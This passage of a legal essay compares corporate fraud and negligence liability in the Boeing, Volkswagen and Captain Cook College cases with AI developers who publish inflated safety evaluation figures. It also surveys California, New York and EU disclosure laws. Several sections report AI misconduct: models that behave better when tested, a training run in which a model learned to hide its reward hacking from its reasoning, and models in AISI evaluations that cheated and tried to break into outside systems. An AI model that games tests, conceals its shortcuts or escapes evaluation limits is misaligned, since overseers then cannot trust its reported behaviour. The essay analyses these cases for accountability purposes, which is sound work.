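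O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, finding that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. The families appealed. On 31 March 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing had ended the agreement by breaching it. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025. On the main issue, whether dropping the case was in the public interest, they held that the law on victims' rights gave them no power to review O'Connor's decision.

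The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling created a "mootness" loophole for companies (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on 22 May 2026 and issued an amended opinion the same day. Its ruling took formal effect on 18 June (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

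### Cars that no certificate covered

Volkswagen would have been in serious trouble even if prosecutors had found no guilty employee, because American emissions law defines a defeat device without reference to anyone's intentions. The definition starts with any element of a car's design that senses something, such as speed or temperature, and uses it to adjust the emission controls. Manufacturers must disclose and justify each of these elements. It counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet, with three main exceptions:

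- The standard test substantially includes those conditions.
- The car needs the adjustment to prevent damage or an accident.
- The adjustment does no more than starting the engine requires.

This definition of "defeat device" is broader than the usual one because the device need not detect a test. For example, software that weakens emissions controls whenever the air is colder than in the laboratory could be a defeat device even if its designers never thought about the test.

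When the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, it relied on two prohibitions in the Clean Air Act. One forbids selling a new car that isn't covered by an EPA certificate, whatever the seller knew or intended. A certificate covers only cars built as the manufacturer described them, so it did not cover Volkswagen's cars, which contained hidden software. The other forbids selling or installing a part whose main effect is to defeat the emission controls, if the company knew *or should have known* about that use. Violating the first prohibition alone carried a penalty of up to $37,500 a car, or about $22 billion for some 590,000 cars. Volkswagen paid much less in civil penalties, but it could not have avoided them by proving that its managers were honest.

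Companies cannot be convicted of crimes in Germany, but they can be fined when managers fail to supervise their staff properly. Prosecutors used this rule to fine Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. Only €5 million of that was punishment, the maximum for a negligent failure. The other €995 million removed the company's profit from the violation.

### A negligent press release

The SEC pursued Boeing over what the company told investors after the crashes. In a press release a month after the first crash, Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing had already concluded internally that MCAS posed a continuing safety problem and had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg told investors and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although the company had found documents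 suggesting otherwise.

In September 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC alleged only negligence, under the parts of section 17(a) that do not require scienter. The facts it described could have supported a more serious accusation, at least against Muilenburg. By alleging negligence, the SEC avoided a dispute over what he believed and still obtained a penalty almost as large as the 2021 criminal penalty.

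Private investors must prove scienter. One of their suits over the MAX's safety was still undecided in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court agreed in May to review whether the investors could sue as a class.

### The board that had no safety committee

Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which the courts trace to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

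To win an oversight claim, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Bad decisions and ordinary carelessness are not enough, so these claims usually fail, although Delaware courts have become more willing to allow them where safety is central to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

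In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against Boeing's directors proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to the board. Zurn had to assume these allegations were true. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

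In this kind of suit, the directors are at fault for how they organised the flow of information to themselves, so the claim does not depend on Forkner. It can succeed even if no director knew what MCAS did and nobody lied to the FAA. It is therefore one of the few claims that address the cause of the problem in Version 2, where nobody compares Ben's list of leaked requests with Ana's results. But directors can satisfy the duty fairly easily. If an AI developer's board received a safety report every quarter and read it, its members would probably be protected even if the reports contained the false 97%. The shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so the money goes to the company, and customers who relied on a false statement get nothing.

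### The same cases without a guilty employee

Prosecutors used the same doctrine against both companies, but the case against Boeing depended on fewer people. If one of Volkswagen's supervisors had turned out to be innocent, prosecutors could still have relied on five others. The charge against Boeing would have failed if either of its two pilots had honestly misunderstood what MCAS did.

The difference in rank would have mattered even more in England. Volkswagen's Supervisor A, who had 10,000 employees under him, would almost certainly be a senior manager under the current British rule. He might not have been a directing mind under the older rule, because he ranked below the board. Forkner and his colleague probably would not have met either test, so a prosecutor would have had to charge Boeing with failing to prevent their fraud.

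Version 2 of each case is a hypothetical in which nobody meant to deceive anyone. Volkswagen's engineers might have copied a function that Audi had written to make engines quieter, without noticing that it switched off on the road. The Boeing version is roughly what Forkner's lawyers argued: the engineers knew about the change, the pilots dealt with the regulator, and neither group understood what the other didn't know.

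| Claim | Mental state required | Result if nobody meant to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen: conspiracy to defraud | Intent | Fails |
| Volkswagen: selling uncertified cars | None | Succeeds |
| Volkswagen: German supervision fine | Negligence | Succeeds if managers supervised carelessly |
| Boeing: conspiracy to defraud | Intent, shared by at least two people | Fails |
| Boeing: SEC claim over statements after the crashes | Negligence | Succeeds if Boeing was careless |
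| Boeing: suit against the directors | Bad faith in overseeing safety | Could succeed whatever the pilots knew |

Volkswagen would probably have paid less if no employee had meant to deceive. It agreed to pay car owners and an environmental fund about $11 billion when the evidence of deliberate cheating was overwhelming, and a company with an honest explanation would have bargained harder.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluations goes

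A manufacturer's own results, whether from an emissions test or an AI evaluation, cannot show how the product behaves outside the test. The West Virginia researchers could compare the laboratory results with measurements from the road, so they did not need Volkswagen's software or emails. The developer in the running example could be checked in the same way, by comparing the refusal rate in the test with the rate among ordinary users.

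Boeing's case is closer to a system card that becomes misleading after its author learns something new. Suppose Chloe publishes the 97% figure in good faith and Ben tells her about the leak a week later. Her original statement was honest, but if she then repeats the figure to a customer, her position is much like the one prosecutors said Forkner was in after his simulator session. It would not help her to have told a different team at an outside evaluator about the leak if the people relying on the figure never heard of it.

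The comparison is weaker on legal duties. Volkswagen had to meet a numerical limit in a government-designed test and could not sell a car without a certificate. An AI developer usually chooses its own tests and decides how to describe the results. No general American law makes it illegal to sell a model merely because it refuses fewer harmful requests than its system card suggests, so the claim that was easiest to prove against Volkswagen has no direct counterpart. The conspiracy charge also fits poorly, because the law behind it protects the work of government agencies, and a developer usually addresses its system card to the public. The charge would fit better if the developer gave the same false figure to a government body deciding whether to approve the model's release.

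Anyone with an account can test a public AI model by sending it prompts, which is much cheaper than fitting a car with exhaust sensors. But a developer can change the model overnight, whereas the Volkswagens on the road still contained the evidence years later. Outsiders also cannot see how the model answers other users, and they would need those conversations to tell whether it behaves differently when it is not being tested.

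The largest difference is how the behaviour arises. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's switch on purpose, so investigators could trace it through emails and meetings to the people who approved it. The model in Version 4 behaves better under test, but nobody designed it to, so an investigator who searched the developer's files would find no meeting like the one in November 2006.

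## Fault in the company's systems, including its AI models

If no employee is guilty, a court can still ask whether the fault lies in the company's rules, its incentives, or the checks it makes or leaves out. Australia has developed this idea furthest, with a criminal statute on corporate culture and a 2024 High Court decision in which two judges inferred a company's intention from its procedures. Such theories could cover some companies where knowledge is split, as in Version 2. Version 4 is harder to cover because the fault comes from an AI model whose behaviour nobody chose.

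### Corporate culture as a guilty mind

Australia's federal Criminal Code has a special rule for companies charged with offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Under section 12.3, a company has the required mental state if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing either of two things about the company itself:

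- Its culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach.
- It failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part where the offence took place. A court can consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to allow it.

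Suppose the developer's managers praised high safety scores, ignored complaints about leaked test requests, and told writers not to ask how anyone had calculated a figure. Prosecutors could argue that this culture led to the false 97%, even if they could not find a manager who had approved the figure. They would have much less evidence of such a culture in Version 2. The developer has no procedure for comparing Ben's list of leaked requests with Ana's results, but a company can lack a procedure and still expect its staff to be honest.

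The Code's rule on negligence fits Version 2 better. Under section 12.4, a court can add together the conduct of several employees and find the company negligent even if no individual employee was negligent. The evidence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it, which is almost exactly what went wrong between Ben and Chloe. But this rule helps only with offences that can be committed negligently, which excludes fraud.

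Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions. The Australian Law Reform Commission found in 2020 that courts had hardly ever considered them, and Parliament has excluded them from competition law and much of financial regulation. So there is little evidence of how a court would distinguish a bad culture from ordinary disorganisation.

### The college that dropped its safeguards

Lawyers have learned more about fault in a company's systems from a civil case, the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). It concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas for up to $20,000. The government paid the college's fees, and the student then owed the government that amount plus 20%. Students could withdraw without debt until a cut-off date two weeks into each unit.

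The college recruited through outside agents and paid them commission on students who stayed past the cut-off. This gave agents a reason to enrol people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course. The college knew some agents were doing this and recorded more than 200 complaints between 2014 and 2016.

Two checks protected students. About 48 hours after an application, a staff member phoned the applicant, without the agent present, to make sure they understood the commitment. The college also withdrew students before the cut-off if they had not taken part online and nobody could reach them. By May 2015 about half of the recruits were leaving before their first cut-off, largely because of these withdrawals. Agents disliked the checks and took their recruits to other colleges.

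On 7 September 2015 the college stopped the withdrawals and let agents start the phone call themselves, with the applicant beside them. About three weeks earlier, its corporate services manager had urged the chief executive to keep both checks. The college's monthly revenue from the loan programme rose from $326,125 in August to about $18.9 million in December. Of the students who enrolled after the change and passed their first cut-off, 86.5% never logged in to the learning system. One support officer could reach only about a tenth of the 400 to 500 students assigned to her.

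Australian consumer law prohibits "unconscionable" business conduct, meaning conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. The prohibition can apply to a system of conduct, even if no one identifies a particular victim. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to misbehave, and that weakening a safeguard was at most a poor commercial judgment.

The High Court dismissed the college's appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot accepted that the difference between intending agents' misconduct and intending to earn more while misconduct was common "is real". But they held that the law did not require the college to have intended the misconduct, and that the college had taken advantage of harm it knew was already widespread.

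### What a system shows about intention

Justices Gordon and Edelman, writing separately, found that the college *had* intended the harmful enrolments. Both drew on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor whose theory of "systems intentionality" holds that a company's systems reveal and embody its intentions. A system coordinates steps towards a goal, so a court can work out the goal from the steps. Gordon suggested looking for evidence in sales scripts, pay criteria, complaint procedures, audit results, patterns of harm to customers and the default settings of automated programs.

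Edelman explained that a company can have an intention that no individual in it holds. In his view, a person or company intends what it chooses as a goal or as a means to one, and foreseeing a consequence, even as inevitable, is only evidence of intention. The college's goal was profit, and the bad enrolments were its means of making it.

The college's accounts support him. It kept about $54.2 million in fees from students who enrolled after the change, and $46.1 million of that was for students who had never logged in. If those students had withdrawn, the plan to raise revenue would mostly have failed.

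Two days after the decision, Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, told fellow lawyers that the two judges had arguably set out theories applicable across civil and criminal law. Her record of the case at the University of Western Australia describes their reasoning as consistent with her model. She has an obvious interest in that reading, and a court could confine their remarks to unconscionable conduct. The facts also did not require a theory that finds a company at fault when no individual is, because the college's chief executive had admitted knowing involvement shortly before trial, and the courts found that a senior executive of its parent company was knowingly involved too.

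The main objection to inferring intention from systems is that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad purpose. Hospitals spread infections without intending to, and an AI developer's testing procedure can produce inflated scores because it is badly designed. If courts inferred purpose from results, they could find careless companies dishonest. The trial judge in the college case recognised this difference, saying that the situation "would have been quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it.

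Bant's supporters can reply that a court should look at what the company did once it knew about the harm. A partner campus of the college had operated without the two checks, and an audit in late 2014 found that about 85% of the campus's students who passed the first cut-off had never logged in. The college discussed that audit, removed its own checks the following year, and kept claiming fees from the resulting enrolments until September 2016. A company that keeps a harmful and profitable system after a clear warning has at least accepted the harm. Managers may honestly doubt a warning or be slow to act, so the warning is not conclusive, but these explanations become less believable with each further warning.

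In Version 2 the developer has had no warning. It would have published the system card even if the test requests had not leaked, so it was not relying on the inflated score to achieve anything. Suppose instead that leaks had inflated the scores in three earlier cards, and that after each one a different manager had rejected a routine check because corrected scores were hurting sales. A court could then infer that the company relied on inflated scores to sell its models, even if no manager had known of more than one leak. Bant's theory adds most in cases like this, where nobody saw the whole pattern.

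### Judging a company as jurors judge a person

In *Corporate Criminal Minds*, Diamantis proposes a broader method, in which jurors would infer a company's mental state as they do a person's, by deciding which mental state best explains what it did in the circumstances. They would treat the company as a whole instead of looking for a guilty employee. He cites research in cognitive science suggesting that people already use the same mental processes to judge groups and individuals.

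Jurors using this method in Version 2 would probably conclude that poor organisation explains the false figure better than deceit. They might think differently if the developer's records showed that its engineers reran tests after bad scores but never after good ones. Each engineer might have behaved honestly, since a surprisingly bad score is a natural reason to look for a mistake. But together they would have corrected only the errors that hurt the company. A company that knew about this pattern and let it continue would seem much more likely to have wanted flattering results.

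People's judgments of intention depend partly on whether they disapprove of the outcome. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who approved a profitable programme and said he didn't care how it affected the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. Jurors who have just heard about a serious accident may therefore see intent where there was only indifference, and Diamantis's method would do little to stop them.

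### Can a company lie when no employee does?

Philosophers have asked whether a company can lie. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive. A company can therefore lie through a press officer who honestly believes the statement. But on her account a group believes something only if a significant share of the members with decision-making authority believe it, so a company could not lie about a fact that none of those members had noticed.

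Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose *Group Agency* (2011) Edelman cited in the college case, hold that a group's beliefs can differ more from its members' beliefs. For example, a committee of three might have to decide whether the 97% figure is misleading. The members agree that it is misleading if the answer to each of three questions is yes, and they vote on each question separately.

| | Did many test requests leak? | Does the model memorise leaked requests? | Would that raise the score much? | So is the figure misleading? |
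| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, under its own rule |

No member of the committee thinks the figure is misleading, but the committee's rule commits it to the conclusion that it is. If the company publishes the figure without a warning, it contradicts its own official finding. List and Pettit can say that the company believes the figure is misleading, but on Lackey's account the company does not believe this, because nobody with authority does.

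Even on List and Pettit's view, publication would not be a lie unless the company also intended to deceive. A court would probably care less about what the company believed than about why it ignored its own finding, since ignoring it would be good evidence of recklessness. In Version 2, no committee ever considered a leak, so the company had no such finding to ignore, and it did not lie under either theory.

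### A defeat device that nobody designed

The model in Version 4 refuses 97% of harmful requests in tests but only 70% from ordinary users. Ferrara's definition of a defeat device can cover this model because none of its three elements refers to intent. Stated precisely, they all concern some measurable feature of the model's input:

1. **Discriminator.** The feature appears at different rates in tests and in ordinary use.
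2. **Concealed swap.** The model behaves differently when the feature is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. **Gap.** As a result, the model scores better in tests than in ordinary use.

Suppose the feature is tidy formatting, which appears in 95% of test requests but 5% of users' requests. The model refuses 98.5% of harmful requests with tidy formatting and 68.5% of those without it.

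- **Refusal rate in tests:** 0.95 × 98.5% + 0.05 × 68.5% = 97%
- **Refusal rate with users:** 0.05 × 98.5% + 0.95 × 68.5% = 70%

The gap of 27 percentage points is the difference in how often the feature appears (90 points) multiplied by the difference in the model's behaviour (30 points). A developer could therefore reduce the gap by making its tests look more like ordinary use or by training the model to ignore formatting.

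A gap alone does not prove there is a defeat device. Users may simply make requests that are harder for the model to recognise as harmful, which Ferrara treats as an ordinary difference between two sets of inputs. To distinguish the two explanations, testers could tidy the formatting of users' requests without changing the meaning, then run them again. If refusals rose from about 70% to about 98%, formatting would be the likely cause. Ferrara proposes a procedure for varying five kinds of cue separately, but has not yet tested it on real models.

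The definition also covers the leak in the other three versions. Ferrara counts memorised test questions as a defeat device because the model in effect recognises them and answers them better. The model in Version 1, where Chloe is dishonest, therefore has the same defeat device as the model in Version 2, where everyone is honest. The definition helps to find a fault but not to decide who is to blame. Even the word "concealed" can mislead, because an operator meets that condition by failing to declare a switch it does not know about.

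Ferrara separates *engineered* devices, which an operator builds, from *emergent* ones, which arise in training. Nineteen of the paper's 30 documented cases are emergent, but Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate the categories, so the count is weak evidence of how common emergent devices are. Critics also dispute whether some of the experiments prompted the behaviour they were meant to detect. Ferrara would like AI law to impose strict liability for engineered devices, as emissions law does, but leaves liability for emergent ones to a later paper.

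### How training can teach concealment by accident

A mistake at Google shows how a model can learn to conceal something its developer wanted to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

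Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably taught the model not to mention its hacking.

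If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. A safety team that relied on that reasoning would have seen the model discuss shortcuts less while it was taking more of them.

Nobody at Google meant to teach the model to hide anything. But the next developer to make this mistake will have been publicly warned, and Anthropic has already made similar errors more than once, as Redwood Research complained. Under Bant's theory, a company that kept using a training process after learning that it taught models to hide things would find it hard to call the result an accident.

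Models can also mislead their testers by cheating. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers tests of hacking ability. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked computers outside the exercise. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

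AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. When asked about their conduct, models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks could sometimes be a real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. A model's records would therefore be poor evidence of whether it meant to deceive, because it may have meant to even if its reasoning never mentions cheating, and its later explanation may not describe why it acted.

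### Can the company answer for its model?

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses the "responsibility gap" that arises when an AI model, which cannot itself be guilty of a crime, causes harm that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Krook considers it impractical to punish AI systems themselves, and instead proposes holding developers responsible for public harms and systemic risks through corporate governance rules and strict liability offences.

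A company can already be responsible for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which turned on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot knew.

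Diamantis goes further in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), arguing that the law should treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by replacing people with software. An AI developer's own model would easily qualify, at least while the developer is running it.

This would matter most if AI systems did the work of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose an AI agent had both the list of leaked requests and the test results, calculated the 70%, and still wrote 97% in the system card. If a human employee had done this, a court would have good evidence of knowledge. Under existing rules, courts look for a human being's knowledge, so the company might escape liability under a law that requires knowledge. Diamantis's proposal would close that gap, but courts would still have to decide what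 it means for an AI agent to know or intend something.

It would help less in Version 4, where a human wrote the card and the model was only tested. The model there is most like an employee who works carefully when inspectors visit and carelessly the rest of the time. If that employee meant to fool the inspectors, the employer could be liable for the deception. But there is no evidence in Version 4 that the model meant to fool anyone, and it first misled the developer's own staff.

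Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts for an automated system in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program written largely by one of its directors. He had set an extreme fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program lacked enough market data. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems stopped it receiving market prices. Quoine's software automatically bought ether for customers whose accounts had fallen short of the required collateral, and B2C2's program sold it to them at about 250 times the market rate.

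Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 must have known it. The majority held that the programs had no knowledge of their own, since they only did what people had programmed them to do, so it looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had not set the price to exploit other traders' mistakes, so the contracts were valid and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

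Under the majority's approach, a court would look at what the AI developer's staff knew from training until publication, so the company would have no guilty mind in Version 4. The comparison is imperfect because B2C2's programmer chose the price of 10 bitcoins himself, whereas nobody at the developer chose to make the model refuse more often during testing. If anything, this difference makes it harder to treat the model's behaviour as somebody's intention.

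A court could also attribute the model's conduct to the developer by following Edelman's reasoning in the college case. He accepted that a company can be responsible for "the actions of automated processes" if they arise from a system built with the authority of its senior people. The developer's training and testing could be such a system. But the court would still have to find that the developer had chosen better behaviour under test as a goal or a means, and in Version 4 the developer did not know that the model behaved better under test.

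### Publishing without checking

In Version 4, the company's staff wrote that the model refuses 97% of harmful biology requests, but they had measured only how it behaved in a test. A claimant could argue that the company was at fault for making the broader claim without checking it, and would not need to attribute the model's behaviour to the company.

The company could have checked by comparing the test with a sample of users' conversations or by disguising the test requests as ordinary ones. It could also have stated in the card that it had not measured refusals in ordinary use.

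Whether it was careless to do none of this depends on what careful developers do. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, to make sure that cheating has not inflated them. In Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, the assessment of chemical and biological risks has a section on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise tests. A claimant could cite both as evidence that competent evaluators now expect models to behave differently when tested. That argument would have been much weaker a few years ago, when there was little published evidence of the problem.

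The developer would have a good answer if it had made these checks and they had not revealed the problem. AISI warns that its own methods may become less effective as models become more capable. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still publish a false figure. In that case, its systems are not at fault either.

If the company later learns that the real rate is 70% but leaves the 97% figure in the card, it can no longer blame the model, and the ordinary rules on employees' knowledge may apply. Until then, the best case against the company is usually negligence.

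## AI disclosure laws that do not require intent to deceive

Fraud law usually doesn't cover careless safety claims, but California and New York have passed laws for AI developers that do. Both laws forbid misleading statements about the most serious risks, and neither requires proof that anyone meant to mislead. A developer that made such a statement honestly escapes liability only if the statement was also reasonable. The EU can fine developers that negligently give its regulators misleading information.

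### Who must comply in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

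Large developers have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain these summaries, so the largest developers must now publish much of what they used to publish by choice.

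"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
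- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

### What developers may not say

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own framework. Neither ban mentions intent, knowledge or recklessness. Both bans cover statements outside system cards, so a blog post or an interview could violate them too.

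Only the state's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misdescribes its risks breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53.

A large developer can also owe the penalty for failing to follow its framework, whatever it said in public. The law's exception for honest statements does not cover that failure.

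### Why honesty is not enough

The two bans do not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". On the ordinary reading, the statement must meet both conditions.

| | The statement was reasonable | The statement was unreasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The developer was honest** | No violation | Violation |
| **The developer was dishonest** | Violation | Violation |

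An honest but careless developer can therefore be liable, which makes this close to a negligence rule. It is stricter than ordinary negligence because the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or suffered a loss. The developer may also have to prove that it was careful. SB 53 does not specify who has the burden of proof, but courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies.

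Courts try to avoid readings that make words useless. That is a reason to reject a developer's argument that the two conditions express a single idea, roughly that honest people should not be punished, because the word "reasonable" would then add nothing. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally. It wrote that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information", and an honest mistake leaves them as badly informed as a lie does.

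The developer has a better chance of persuading a court to interpret "reasonable" generously. Safety testing is a young field with few agreed standards, and a check that seems obvious after a scandal may have been unusual at the time of the evaluation.

### Whose good faith, and reasonable for whom?

Good faith is a state of mind, so in Version 2, where knowledge is split, a court has to decide whose mind to examine. Chloe is the natural choice because she wrote the sentence, and she believed it. Considering Ben's state of mind as well would not change the result, because he did not know that anyone was about to publish a figure.

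The harder question is which information a court should use to judge whether the statement was reasonable. It could consider only what Chloe had in front of her, which was the figure from Ana, or everything the company had, including Ben's list.

The wording favors judging the statement from the company's position rather than Chloe's. The ban applies to the developer, and the exception depends on whether the statement was reasonable, not on whether its writer was. If only Chloe's information counted, a company could best protect itself by telling its writers as little as possible. The judges in the Westinghouse case refused to reward that arrangement.

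Under SB 53, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have compared Ben's list with Ana's results before publishing. A reasonable developer probably would have, since the comparison takes a few minutes. The court would not have to find that the company knew about the leak. The company might object that this still relies on collective knowledge, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in the Science Applications case. But the judges there were interpreting a law that Congress had not meant to cover ordinary negligence.

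Good faith would affect the outcome of a case only if the statement was reasonable but someone at the company did not believe it. Suppose Ben searches the training data carefully and finds nothing. An editor then approves the 97% figure despite being privately convinced that the test is worthless, and the figure turns out to be wrong. A court would have to decide whether to attribute the editor's disbelief to the company.

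### New York drops "knowingly"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, reportedly banned only *knowing* false statements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals that text and replaces it with bans that omit the word "knowing" and match California's almost word for word, including the exception for statements that are honest and reasonable. The new text applies from 1 January 2027.

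Removing one word changes what the state must prove in two versions of the running example. Under a ban on knowing falsehoods, the state could win in Version 2 only by persuading a court to combine what Ana, Ben and Chloe each knew. In Version 3, it would have to prove that the manager who cancelled the rerun was willfully blind. Under the new text, the state can win in both versions by showing that the figure was materially misleading, unless the company acted reasonably.

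New York is stricter than California in several other ways. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider requiring further disclosures. California's attorney general has no comparable power, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed a draft provision that would have let the attorney general make rules about the law's main definitions.

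New York also imposes strict liability in one small area. Large developers must register their owners and contact details with the new office, which can charge $1,000 for each day that false information in the registration goes uncorrected, with no exception for honest mistakes.

### Audits in Illinois and fines in Europe

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says no earlier state law required. An audit could also affect what counts as "reasonable" in the other states. If an auditor had warned a developer that it never checked its tests for leaks, the developer would find it hard to defend the next inflated score.

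Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if the provider "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose the fines. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

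The rule on misleading information is narrower than the American bans in one respect, because it covers only what a company tells the Commission, not what it publishes. If the Commission asked for the biology test results and the company sent the 97% figure, the rule would apply. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so the company might breach that duty just by relying on a test full of leaked requests.

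The EU may be able to fine a company under the AI Act without identifying a careless employee. In a 2023 data protection case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company without first identifying the individual responsible, and that management need not have known about the breach. The court was interpreting a different law, but fines under both laws require intention or negligence, and the AI Act uses the same words for that requirement.

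### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the meaning of a sentence. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

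OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

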